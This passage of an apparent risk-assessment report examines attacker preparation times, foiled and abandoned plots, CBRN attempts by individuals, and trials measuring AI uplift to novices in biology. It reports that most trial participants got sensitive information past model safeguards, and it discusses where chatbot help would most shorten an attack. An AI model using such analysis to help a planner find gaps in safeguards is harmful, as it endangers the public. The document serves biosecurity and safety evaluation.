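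The 25% is also lower than comparable figures from public records, which range from about 36% to 58%, even though fuller records should produce a higher figure. The FBI may have used a stricter definition, or researchers working from press reports may have given too much weight to witnesses who said afterwards that they had known. Either way, it would be unsafe to assume that most lone attackers have a confidant who could report their preparations.

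The table sets the three government studies side by side.

| | Active shooters, 2000–2013 | Lone offenders, 1972–2015 | Mass attackers, 2016–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 63 | 52 | 180 |
| Somebody was concerned beforehand | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| Disclosure before the attack | 56% leaked violent intent | 25% had someone who knew of the research, planning or preparation | 66% made threatening or otherwise concerning statements |
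| Ideology or hatred of a group as a motive | under 7% | all, by selection | 18% of attacks |
| Used firearms | all, by selection | two-thirds | 73% of attacks |

Of the 63 active shooters, 83% had someone speak to them directly about their behaviour, and 54% had someone who noticed and did nothing. Somebody reported 41% of them to the police for some kind of behaviour. But Silver and colleagues found no case in which a bystander reported leakage, the most specific kind of warning, to the police, though more than half of the shooters had leaked. The researchers suspect that people feared overreacting or did not know how the police would respond.

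A report to the police doesn't always lead to action either. A 21-year-old reportedly killed 23 people at a superstore in August 2019 with a rifle he had bought 45 days earlier. According to lawyers for the family, his mother phoned the police within days of the purchase because she was worried about his age and inexperience with guns. An officer asked whether her son was suicidal or had made threats. She said no, and the officer told her that her son owned the gun legally. Her warning came more than a month before the attack, early enough for almost any response, but what she told the officer gave him little reason to act.

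The U.S. Secret Service recorded when the first and most recent warning signs appeared for each of the 180 attackers. It counted worrying statements, concern from others, changes in behaviour and open planning as warning signs.

| Timing of the signs | Share of attackers |
|---|---|
| First sign more than five years before the attack | 36% |
| First sign more than a year before | 59% |
| Most recent sign within a week of the attack | 52% |
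| Most recent sign on the same day | 33% |

The late signs are clearer than the early ones but leave little time to respond. A fifth of the attackers said something worrying or alarmed somebody in the two hours before the attack, which is too late for almost any response except an emergency call. Of the 41 who had threatened their eventual targets, only 16 had said where they would attack and 14 had said when. The Secret Service therefore advises communities not to wait for a direct and specific threat.

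As in earlier samples, technology companies had little opportunity to notice. Only 23% of the 180 had made worrying statements online. Among the 136 who had made such statements or caused concern in some other way, families held relevant information on 73%, and an online company or website did on 7%. Of the 22 active shooters who threatened or confronted their targets, 21 did so in person.

None of these studies shows how well the signs predict violence. Silver and colleagues compared their shooters with the general population only on mental health and suicidal behaviour, and they warn against using the behaviours they found as a checklist. Many people lose their tempers, make dark jokes or buy guns, and hardly any of them attack anyone. Relatives interviewed by police after a killing are also likely to remember things that had seemed unimportant.

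### Why active shooters are quicker than terrorists

In the 55 cases that Schuurman and colleagues studied, lone attackers typically spent months or years preparing. Among the active shooters whose preparation time the FBI could determine, more than half took less than a week. Several differences between the two groups help to explain this gap.

Motive is probably the most important factor. The FBI researchers found a grievance behind 79% of the active shootings, most often over a relationship or a job, while ideology or hatred of a group accounted for less than 7%. Someone with a personal grievance usually knows from the start whom he wants to hurt and where to find them. In 73% of cases the shooter had a known connection with the place he attacked, often a current or former workplace for adults and nearly always their school for minors. Such a person doesn't need to learn his way around.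 Only 14% of the shooters approached or watched their target beforehand, and those without a connection to the site were significantly more likely to do so. A terrorist who wants to make a political point has many possible targets, and most of the 52 lone offenders chose one that was central to their ideology.

The groups also differed in their weapons, as all the active shooters used guns, while about a quarter of the lone offenders used explosives, which usually take longer to prepare. The trigger for an attack may also come suddenly. Of the 50 shooters with a clear grievance, 22 had experienced a related event, such as losing a lawsuit or a job, generally not long before the shooting. The researchers think these events hastened the attack but were not what first led the shooter toward it.

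The remaining gap has more to do with measurement. The earlier datasets give averages, while the FBI gives the share above a cut-off. If the 25 quick shooters took four days each and the other 21 averaged six months, the overall average would be about 12 weeks, even though most of the group took less than a week. The FBI also counted only efforts to get the means for the attack, whereas the earlier averages seem to include guns and training acquired for other reasons.

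Both kinds of study find that most attackers think about violence for some time before they act, and that people around them generally notice something is wrong. Both also include cases with very short preparation, though only the FBI's study reports how many.

Neither result applies directly to the attackers whom AI developers worry about most. Active shooters have better-dated records, but they mostly attack over personal disputes with ordinary guns, so they are a poor model for someone who needs technical help. The ideological attackers are closer in motive, and more of them tried to build something, but their dates are much less reliable. Still, a developer could not reasonably cite the long averages as proof that lone attackers in general need more than a month.

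### Official claims that the time is shrinking

Security officials say attackers now move faster. Australia raised its terrorism threat level in August 2024. In *National Terrorism Threat Level*, the head of ASIO, the country's domestic intelligence agency, said individuals were moving to violence with "little or no warning, and little or no planning", and that some acts were almost spontaneous. He cited eight attacks or disruptions in the previous four months that either involved alleged terrorism or were under investigation as possible terrorism. He said he could not discuss those cases in detail and gave no preparation times for them.

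The same official had used some of this language in November 2022, when he said his biggest concern remained a lone individual who goes to violence with little or no warning, according to a transcript published as the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *National terrorism threat level* (2022). The word "remained" suggests that the concern was older still. If there was already almost no warning in 2022, a similar statement in 2024 is weak evidence that warning times had since become shorter.

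In a speech the following year, the agency's director-general said that events had borne out its August 2024 warning to expect spikes in politically motivated violence (ASIO, 2025). His claim was about the amount of violence, and it doesn't show that individual attackers prepared faster. He added that ASIO's work on future threats is usually classified, so the agency may hold better data than it can publish.

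American statements are less specific. In testimony to Congress each year from 2020 to 2024, the FBI director described the greatest terrorist threat to the country in much the same way, as lone actors or small cells who typically radicalise online and use easily accessible weapons. Such weapons imply less preparation, but he did not say how long anyone had taken to prepare.

The official claims also mix up several intervals. Radicalisation, the process of adopting an extreme belief, can speed up without any change in the time between buying a weapon and using it. "Little or no warning" may mean that the security service had none, even though the family had been worried for years. Among the American mass attackers, 59% had shown a first sign more than a year before the attack, but an agency that learned of them only on the day could fairly say it had no warning.

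Officials may still be right, since intelligence officers see plots that never become public. Showing this would require the dates when many attackers took their first steps, coded the same way over several years. The Secret Service's data on when attackers got their guns are among the few published figures that come close, but they cover 50 attacks over five years, too few to compare one year with the next.

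## Plots that were stopped, failed or were given up

All 63 active shooters in the FBI's study and all 180 mass attackers in the Secret Service's went through with an attack. Studies like these leave out people whom the police arrested in time and people who changed their minds. Those people probably needed longer to prepare than the attackers did, because the police have more time to find a slow plot and the planner has more time to lose interest. The studies therefore probably understate how long plotters take to prepare.

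Suppose 100 people start preparing on the same day. Half need one month and half need twelve, and every month one in ten of those still preparing drops out, through arrest or a change of mind. About 45 of the quick planners and 14 of the slow ones go on to attack, so the quick planners make up 76% of the attackers but only half of those who started. The attackers prepared for 3.6 months on average, although the 100 plans needed an average of 6.5 months.

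A developer estimating how many attacks would happen before a repair needs the mix among people who finish. To judge how much longer someone who got past the safeguards today is likely to take, it needs the mix among everyone still preparing.

Adding foiled plots to a sample corrects part of this error but introduces an opposite one, because an arrest cuts a plot short. Standard statistical methods treat such a plot as censored, meaning that its recorded length is a minimum. Schuurman and colleagues instead averaged arrests and attacks together. The standard methods would not fully solve the problem either. They assume that the timing of an arrest is unrelated to how close the person was to attacking, but police often step in because an attack looks near.

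### What the main collections count

Foiled plots are harder to study than attacks. According to a Belfer Center policy brief, intelligence successes get less publicity than failures, and several of the most widely available public terrorism databases leave out foiled attacks.

*Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, covers 121 plots between 1993 and 2017, drawn from news reports and government documents. START called a plot successful if the planned violent act took place, however many people it hurt, and foiled if somebody intervened, such as the police, a relative or a passer-by. A plot failed, by START's definition, if it ended because the plotters made a mechanical mistake or changed their minds. One plot could fall under several headings. Fifteen plots succeeded completely and another ten in part. Intervention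 wholly or partly foiled 82%.

*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) covers 86 plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009, regardless of ideology. It counts a plot as executed if the attacker tried to carry it out, even if the attempt failed, as when a passenger's bomb did not explode on a flight on Christmas Day 2009. It counts a plot as foiled only if the threat was genuine, which excludes hoaxes and cases that ended in acquittal. Of the 86 plots, 18 were executed and the authorities foiled 68, or about 80%.

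That 80% depends heavily on which plots the researchers counted. They wanted plots meant to cause casualties or catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure, so they excluded more than 135 attacks on property by animal rights and environmental groups. None of those attacks had been foiled, and including them would have lowered the share stopped to about 31%. The researchers had sound reasons to exclude them, since such attacks get little press coverage and low priority from investigators. But the difference suggests that the share stopped partly depends on how hard the police were looking.

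The Countering Lone-Actor Terrorism project covered only people acting alone, in 30 European countries from 2000 through 2014. Palombi and Gomis (2016), in *Lone-Actor Terrorism: Policy Paper 2*, report 72 attacks, of which 24 were fatal. They count 195 deaths, an average of 1.99 per plot, which implies about 98 plots, so roughly 26 never reached an attack. None of the nine variables they analysed records how a plot was discovered.

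| Collection | Plots | Reached an attack | Stopped beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| START: US jihadist plots, 1993–2017 | 121 | 21% had at least some success | 82% wholly or partly foiled |
| Strom and colleagues: US plots of all kinds, 1999–2009 | 86 | 21% | 79% |
| Palombi and Gomis: European lone attackers, 2000–2014 | about 98 | 73% | about 27% |
| Schuurman and colleagues: lone attackers, Europe and North America | 55 | 74%, including 13% that failed in execution | 26% |

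The recorded share of plots that police stopped is three times as large in America as in Europe, but the real difference may be smaller. The two American collections include groups, which informants can join. The European project seems to have counted many minor attacks, since two-thirds of the attacks it recorded killed nobody. European authorities may also publish less about the plots they stop.

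Other counts of European lone attackers give quite different totals. CIDOB, using press coverage, counted only 56 incidents by 46 people over a longer period, 2001 to 2021, and some of those were failed or foiled plots. CIDOB explains that a case can be missed when it is too small for the press, when the country's courts do not treat it as terrorism, or when nobody can establish a political motive. All three reasons would apply to a planner who gives up before doing anything illegal.

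The newest American collection is far larger. HSToday's *Report Tracks Nearly 3,000 Terrorism and Targeted Violence Incidents Across U.S.* describes a START database of 2,976 successful, failed and foiled incidents from 2023 through 2025, including hate crimes and school and workplace violence. Of these, 26% caused casualties. The other 74% include both foiled plots and attacks that were carried out but hurt nobody, so 74% is not the share of plots that were stopped.

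### How plots come to light

Strom and colleagues studied 68 foiled plots. The first clue came from federal law enforcement in 20 of them, members of the public in 20, and state or local police in 15, together just over 80%. Intelligence work supplied the first clue in the other 13, though the researchers expect the true number to be higher because some intelligence successes stay secret. Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, similarly concluded that agencies usually disrupt a plot after obtaining precise information about it, mostly through domestic, ground-level work, and less often by piecing together faint signals.

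In 29 of the 68 cases, the authorities received a report of a specific plot. A member of the public came forward in 12 of these, and in another 12 the would-be attacker had asked an undercover agent or informant to help. Investigators found three through online solicitation, and in the other two the plotters threatened their targets directly. Police discovered 12 more plots by chance while dealing with other crimes, from robberies to traffic offences. Another 10 came to light through reports of suspicious behaviour, and the remaining 17 through links to known suspects or earlier terrorist activity.

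Practical preparation gave away very few of the 68 plots. Stockpiled weapons or materials were never the first clue, though searches often turned them up later, and only one case began with a report that somebody might be watching a target. Plotters mostly exposed themselves by dealing with other people. Twelve plots collapsed because the planner asked for help from someone who was working with the authorities. A planner who asks a chatbot instead avoids that risk, unless the developer notices the conversation.

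START used different categories and recorded the main way each plot was foiled. Judging by its percentages, it had this information for 94 plots. Surveillance accounted for 36%, informants for 29%, tips from the community for 14%, intervention on the spot for 13%, separate investigations for 4% and tips from families for 3%. Few tips came from families, even though earlier studies found that relatives often knew something. Relatives may not have called the police, or the police may already have been watching by the time they did.

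For 114 plots, START also recorded how far the plotters had got when the authorities or others learned of the plot and when it ended. The table separates out the 61 plots discovered when the plotters were only talking about what they wanted to do.

| Furthest stage reached | All plots | Plots discovered at the talking stage |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating intent | 14 | 13 |
| Acquiring the means | 30 | 21 |
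| Practice and training | 2 | 1 |
| Plan laid out | 26 | 14 |
| Implementation | 42 | 12 |
| Total | 114 | 61 |

In 72 of the 114 cases (63%), the plot ended before implementation, so its full length can't be known. Fourteen plotters got no further than talk. They had no preparation time in the sense used here, so it would be a mistake to count them as very quick preparers. Thirty plots came to light only as the plotters were carrying them out, which left almost no time to respond.

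The 12 plots that the authorities knew about from the start but that still reached implementation were mostly undercover operations, in which officers supplied weapons that did not work and waited until the suspect tried to use them. Another 14 ran until the plotters had a plan, probably so that investigators could collect enough evidence to prosecute. In cases like these, the length of the plot depends on the police as well as the plotter. A suspect who receives a fake weapon from an officer may finish preparing sooner than he could have alone, or might never have finished without it. START mentions the criticism that such operations amount to entrapment. Undercover operations are the only kind of foiled plot whose length is not a reliable minimum for preparation time.

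Noticing signs of a plot is not always enough to stop it. Strom and colleagues found that the first clue was enough to start a full investigation in 31 of the 68 foiled plots, while 34 needed further work or a link to another case. They also found earlier clues in 7 of the 18 plots that reached execution. In four, the authorities disregarded the clue or failed to pass it on. Almost a year before the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, police prepared an application to search one attacker's home after a complaint that he was boasting online about building bombs, but they never carried out the search. The other three attackers were already under investigation or court supervision, or had aroused suspicion at an airport the day before.

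People often learn of plots against schools through other pupils. The U.S. Secret Service's *Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021) examined 67 plots that American communities discovered and stopped between 2006 and 2018. Friends, classmates and other peers were the people who most often saw or heard what the plotters said about their plans. The study is evidence that people can act on such warnings, but by design it excludes plots that a pupil dropped without anyone finding out.

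### Whether lone attackers get further than groups

According to Strom and colleagues, lone attackers planned 35 of the 86 plots and carried out nearly 30% of those 35, compared with 16% for groups. They conclude that lone plots were carried out more than twice as often, but these percentages give a ratio of about 1.8. START's figures suggest a wider gap. Among people it classed as definite or possible "lone wolves", 63% had some success. Since only 25 of the 121 plots had any success, this works out at about 12 of 19 lone wolves and 13 of the other 102 plots.

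START's definition explains much of that gap. To count as a lone wolf, a person had to have no outside guidance and no face-to-face contact with anybody he took to be a fellow believer. A man who confides in an informant posing as a sympathiser fails that test, so many of the people caught by informants don't count as lone wolves. About two-thirds of the 121 plots, or roughly 81, involved only one person. Even if every plot that had any success was among these, their success rate would be 31%, about the same as in Strom and colleagues' data.

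By contrast, Smith and colleagues found that lone attackers complete a smaller share of their attacks than groups do, according to Schuurman and colleagues, who give no percentage. Smith and colleagues had expected larger groups to fail more often, because every extra member and every extra act gives somebody a chance to notice.

The studies may disagree because they use different sources. Smith and colleagues use the American Terrorism Study, which tracked 563 failed, foiled or completed incidents through federal prosecutions. Those records leave out attackers who died during their attacks and those tried in state rather than federal court. If lone attackers die in their attacks more often than group members do, court records will miss more of their completed attacks and make them look less successful. Strom and colleagues also used press reports, which include attackers who died. Their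 figures are probably the better guide to how often plots are completed, though they rest on only ten executed lone plots.

Gruenewald, Klein and colleagues (2016) note in *American jihadi terrorism* that few studies had directly compared successful and unsuccessful jihadist plots against the United States, and they set out to compare killings with failed and foiled plots.

In *Patterns of Lone Actor Terrorism in the United States*, Smith, Roberts and colleagues (2015) counted about 2.5 known preparatory acts per incident for lone attackers and 8.4 for groups. The length of planning did not differ between them, so outsiders have about a third as many chances to notice a lone attacker over the same period. Some of the difference comes from meetings, which a lone attacker does not need. Lone attackers' acts may also be undercounted, because investigators learn about some acts only from accomplices.

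The type of weapon also affects how a plot ends. START found more bombings among foiled plots and more armed assaults among successful ones. In the European data, explosives featured in about 32% of plots but caused only 4% of deaths, while firearms caused almost 90%. All the deaths from explosives were in Anders Breivik's bombing of Oslo. Some European attackers hurt mainly themselves. One died when his device went off in a Stockholm street, and another lost a hand and an eye attacking a barracks in Milan. Lack of skill has stopped many lone attackers from killing anyone, and a chatbot could provide some of the skill they lacked.

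### People who gave up

None of these collections gives an abandonment rate (the share of planners who drop their plans in a given period) or counts planners' reasons for dropping them. Strom and colleagues sorted plots into executed and foiled, with no category for abandoned ones, and say that plots which "ended on their own" are probably underreported. Every case in Schuurman and colleagues' sample ended in an attack or an arrest, so nobody in it could have given up for good.

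START comes closest to counting plotters who changed their minds, because its definition of a failed plot includes a change of intention. But it doesn't separate these cases from mechanical mistakes. Sixteen of the 121 plots involved a failure of some kind. Six failed without any success or outside intervention, three had some success, and in the other seven somebody also intervened. So between 0 and 16 of the recorded plotters changed their minds, or at most 13% of the plots.

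That is an upper limit on recorded changes of mind. It gives almost no information about how many people gave up, because most of them would never enter the records. If one more person had planned an attack and dropped it without leaving a record for each of the 121 known plots, between 50% and 57% of all plots would have ended in abandonment. If there were nine such people for each known plot, the share would be at least 90%, and the data are consistent with either figure.

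Arrests also hide abandonment. Some of the 34 plots that the authorities learned of at the talking stage, and that ended then or while the plotters were acquiring the means, would presumably have been abandoned if left alone. START counts them as foiled because the police intervened first. A high foiling rate is therefore compatible with a high abandonment rate.

Without counts, explanations of why people give up are mostly theoretical. Schuurman and colleagues argue that most people can't stay motivated to attack unless they believe the attack is feasible. They also found that 60% of their sample weighed obstacles when choosing a target, such as how well protected it was or whether friends or family might be there. But these people carried on, so the figure is better evidence that obstacles change plans than that they end them. Breivik, for example, continued with his plot after failing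 to buy weapons in Prague. People who give up one plan may also carry out another. The man who attacked an American newsroom in 2018 had earlier considered attacking a court, so a count of abandoned plans could include people who later committed violence.

If Schuurman and colleagues are right that people persist with a plan when they believe they can carry it out, a capable chatbot could lead fewer people to give up by making an attack seem manageable, even if its advice were poor. They did not test this, and a chatbot that refuses or points out how hard the task is might have the opposite effect.

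In *Correlates of Violent Political Extremism in the United States*, LaFree, Jensen and colleagues (2018) compared violent and non-violent extremists and found that violence was more likely among those who lacked stable work or had radical friends, a history of mental illness or a criminal record. *Toward a Profile of Lone Wolf Terrorists* (2014) stresses the wide gap between radical opinion and radical action, and suggests two types of people who cross it. One type is socially isolated, with a grievance, experience with weapons and often signs of mental disorder. The other feels other people's suffering strongly and believes it is his duty to reduce or avenge it.

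An abandonment rate can't be calculated from either work. Non-violent extremists may never have considered an attack, so counting them as people who gave up would greatly inflate the rate. A proper estimate would compare people who began preparing and continued with those who began and stopped. Finding those who stopped would probably require confidential interviews or police files on cases that never came to court.

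### What a monthly rate would mean

A hypothetical example shows why the missing monthly dropout rate matters. If 10% of the remaining planners gave up each month, 90% would still be planning after one month, 81% after two and about 53% (0.9^6) after six. In general, if a share *a* of the remaining planners gives up each month, the share still planning after *t* months is (1 − *a*)^*t*.

| Share giving up each month | Still planning after 1 month | After 6 months | After 12 months |
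|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 89% | 78% |
| 5% | 95% | 74% | 54% |
| 10% | 90% | 53% | 28% |
| 20% | 80% | 26% | 7% |

Abandonment would do little to protect against quick attackers. If 10% of planners gave up each month, nine in ten would still be planning when a developer finished a 30-day repair. Over a year, almost three-quarters would give up. Any model with an assumption about how long novices keep trying implies an abandonment rate, even if it is unstated.

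The calculation assumes that everyone is equally likely to give up and that the chance stays the same from month to month. Real planners surely differ. Suppose half of them would never give up and the other half give up at 20% a month. In the first month, 10% of the whole group drop out, as in the calculation. But after six months 63% remain instead of 53%, and after a year 53% remain instead of 28%, most of them people who would never give up. The number who give up in the first few weeks would therefore be a poor guide to how many last a year.

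Even at a modest abandonment rate, planners who prepare faster are more likely to finish. If a chatbot cut the preparation a plan required from six months to two, the share of planners who lasted long enough to finish would rise from 53% to 81% at the 10% rate. That would mean about 50% more attacks, even if no planner became more skilled or determined. Conversely, if a developer's repair delayed planners by two months, 19% of those who would otherwise have finished would give up first.

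## Chemical and biological attempts by individuals, and trials of AI assistance

AI developers build their strongest safeguards against chemical and especially biological weapons, but these weapons hardly appear in the records of lone attackers described so far. More relevant evidence comes from databases of people who tried to get or use such weapons, and from trials in which volunteers attempted related tasks with or without an AI model.

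### How few people have tried

START keeps databases of attempts by people outside governments to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Lauren Pinson, who wrote *An Army of One* (2014) with Gary Ackerman, compared lone attackers who pursue such weapons with organised groups. START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors* reports that her team examined 458 events between 1990 and 2011. Lone attackers and small cells without ties to a larger group accounted for 14% of them, or about 64 events. Of these, 51% became actual attacks, compared with 42% of the events involving formal organisations. But Pinson said these people hardly resembled "the super-empowered individual of our nightmares", and that their weapons and delivery were less sophisticated than those of organisations.

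Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, describes START's updated collections, which now include crimes with no ideological motive.

| Collection | Period | Size | Share acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideological events | 1990–2024 | 593 events | 14.2% |
| Purely criminal events | Mainly 2014–2023 | 71 events | 87.3% |
| Identified people, any motive | 1932–2024 | 541 people | 34% |

The 14.2% covers only individuals, while Pinson's 14% included small cells. With small cells added, the newer figure is 22%, so either small-scale attempts have become a larger share or START has changed how it classifies them. Of the 184 identified people who acted alone, 136 had criminal motives, 27 had ideological or similar motives, and 21 had unknown motives. A database limited to terrorism would leave out the criminal cases, about three-quarters of the total.

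Biological attempts are rarer still. The ideological events include 284 attacks or attempted attacks, 28 of which involved a biological agent. All the biological attacks since 2011 have involved toxins, which cannot spread from person to person. START has therefore recorded no ideological attacker in that period, alone or in a group, who attempted a contagious attack, the kind developers fear most.

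Skill has not always been necessary to kill many people. Binder counts 12 individuals who each killed at least five people and together killed 203. All 12 had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. A chatbot would probably have added little to attacks that untrained people carried out without one.

### What the records show about timing

Neither Pinson's summary nor Binder's report gives preparation times. START's researchers use only public material, and Binder notes that officials tell newspapers little about a suspect's background. The most useful official documents, such as presentence reports, are often closed for privacy reasons. Binder recommends more detailed studies of individual plots, and reliable start dates would have to come from those. Until they are done, Anthropic's assumption that such projects take weeks to months is based more on expert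 judgement than on case records.

A further difficulty is that plotters can change weapons partway, as in two plots that Binder describes. In 2017 a cell in Sydney, directed by Islamic State, dropped its plan for a chemical attack and tried to get a bomb onto an aircraft. When that failed, the cell returned to the chemical plan, and the authorities stopped it. In 2016 a couple in Britain first planned to use a toxin and then turned to a bomb. Both plots involved more than one person, but a lone attacker could also change weapons. The chemical part of such a plot may last a few weeks, while the person prepares for violence for much longer.

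START knows of 32 abandoned plots, 12 of which led to a conventional plot. A repaired safeguard might therefore divert some people instead of stopping them, perhaps toward something they can prepare faster. The 32 are one of the few published counts of plotters who gave up. They are about a tenth of the 309 events that never became attacks, and the true share is surely higher.

A trained insider can skip much of what a novice has to do, because they already have the skills and access. According to Binder, sophisticated biological attempts are extremely uncommon and limited to crimes involving insiders. START's criminal cases also include many insiders, some of whom diverted materials while others used their access to carry out an attack. In one case, a criminal group whose business gave it access to hazardous chemicals carried out five attacks on Hawaiian nightclubs between 2015 and 2017.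 No published timings show how much time insiders save, but they would presumably have the shortest biological preparations, so a developer that responds within a month may be in time to stop a novice but too late to stop an insider.

CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". That wording leaves open whether any of them intended harm.

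### Trials of planning and problem-solving

The first trials found no measurable benefit from AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one in which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack on paper, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. The paper reports no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. With so few teams, the trial could have detected only a very large effect, and the models dated from the summer of 2023.

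A later trial with better models had a very different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The assisted novices beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests that both groups took. The AI models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

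The comparison with experts somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The trial's main limitation is that it measured accuracy on written answers and code, and a person can answer questions about laboratory work correctly without being able to do it.

Anthropic ran similar exercises before releasing Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Five teams of three people planned scenarios with catastrophic potential and, by their own assessment, received moderate to high uplift at most stages. Experts found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic calls the teams non-expert, but it also says the exercise tested teams that combined subject experts, experts in using language models and operational staff. They were probably better equipped than a lone novice.

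In another Anthropic exercise, six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from an imagined disease. Expert graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. If 16 hours is two working days, the teams worked about 36 times as fast. Two of the three teams of general biologists beat all three teams that included plant-disease specialists.

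The 36-fold figure is uncertain because nobody did the work without AI, so the graders had to estimate how long it would have taken. Each team had two people, so the saving in total labour may be half as large. The participants were trained biologists, and they produced only a written plan. Even so, a tenfold saving on planning would be very large, and the graders' lowest estimate implies a twentyfold saving.

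Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller trial in which 20 participants worked for five hours with one of two AI models. Neither model gave novices material uplift. But comparing two models shows little about how either compares with having no AI, and five hours is short for a project that would take weeks. The result matters because Beam is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download it and run a private copy. Reflection cannot fix the safeguards on copies that people already have, so the response time for those copies is in effect unlimited.

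### Trials in the laboratory

Hands-on trials are slower and more expensive, and researchers have published few of them. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The task was a common three-day procedure with harmless materials. Five people used ChatGPT and the internet, and five used the internet alone. Three people with ChatGPT finished on the first attempt, compared with one person without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in ChatGPT's favour about one time in four.

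Participants could try twice. The paper gives the final score as four of five with ChatGPT and three of five without, but its description of the second attempts adds up to only two of five without. The researchers presented the work as a pilot, and they helped people who got stuck, which probably narrowed the difference between the groups. Some ChatGPT users said its long answers slowed them down.

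The largest trial is about fifteen times that size. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, to use the internet either alone or with the leading AI models of mid-2025. The models ran without their usual safety filters. Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together model the steps of making a virus. The virus they used doesn't cause disease. The staff who judged the results did not know who was in which group.

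The researchers had expected AI to double the share of people who finished the three core tasks. Outside forecasters expected much the same improvement.

| Share finishing the core tasks | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecasters' prediction | 27% | 12% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

Too few people finished for the trial to show whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. When they combined results from all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect and some reduction in success, but a fourfold gain, like the one Zhang and colleagues found for tasks done on a computer, is unlikely.

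The clearest effect was on growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks. In the AI group 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. The AI group's average time was also about six days shorter, but this average includes people who never succeeded, counting their time up to the end of the study. Part of the six-day difference therefore comes from more people succeeding, and the AI group's actual gain in speed was smaller. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in speed for the other tasks or for the core sequence as a whole.

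AI did help people get further. The AI group had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

The trial somewhat supports the view that such projects take weeks to months. After eight weeks, 94% of participants had not finished, even though they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to find materials or set anything up. However, they worked only four hours a day, so their 39 sessions came to about four full working weeks, and five people finished without any AI.

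It also gives a rough measure of how many people give up, although the participants were paid volunteers whose motives had nothing in common with an attacker's. Twenty-five of the 153 left early or missed too many sessions, a rate of roughly 9% a month. AI made no visible difference, since 64 people in each group attended regularly. This is only weak evidence against the idea that a chatbot keeps people going, because participants also had pay and a bonus as reasons to stay.

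### Why the AI group did no better

The disappointing result may have occurred because laboratory work depends on practical skill that text cannot teach, or because the AI models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested the second explanation with colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. They reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for one task, assembling pieces of DNA, which begins with a choice people can make entirely on a computer.

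The participants' notebooks show that many people asked for the right pieces along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people who asked for materials as having asked for the right ones. Only 12 of them finished the task, so poor practical skill seemed to be the problem. But in their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, so the success rate for the practical part may have been as high as 41%.

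If all 60 had made the right choices and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. This is an upper estimate, since the people who chose wrongly may also have been less careful in the laboratory. But completing this task was the only one of the 22 steps where the AI group did worse than the internet group, so better advice could have changed the result noticeably.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They conclude that future trials may find more uplift. However, their evidence is about the quality of the advice, and no novice in their analysis used the newer models in a laboratory.

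### What newer models may have changed

The trials with published comparison groups used models from 2025 or earlier, and developers now describe their models as more dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) states that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, meaning abilities unavailable elsewhere. Two months earlier, Anthropic judged that its less capable Sonnet 5 gave only limited uplift to people who lacked the ability to develop such weapons, but was unsure how much the model might speed up people who already had expertise.

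The two laboratory trials recruited people with little or no experience. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. If so, the trials studied people whom AI helps less, and AI would shorten preparation most for people who already needed less time.

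AI also seems to help professionals less with laboratory work than with desk work. A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI widely but that it helps them less in the laboratory, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Better models will not necessarily close that gap soon, because some laboratory work cannot be done faster, even with better advice.

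### How much a faster novice would shorten preparation

How much AI shortens a project depends on how much of the project is desk work. If a project needs *d* days of desk work and *h* days of practical work, and AI makes desk work *s* times as fast, the project takes *d*/*s* + *h* days. The table applies this to a hypothetical 90-day project, assuming desk work becomes ten times as fast. The last column assumes AI also cuts practical work by 10%.

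| Share of desk work | Without AI | Faster desk work | Faster practical work too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90 days | 74 days | 67 days |
| 50% | 90 days | 50 days | 45 days |
| 80% | 90 days | 25 days | 23 days |

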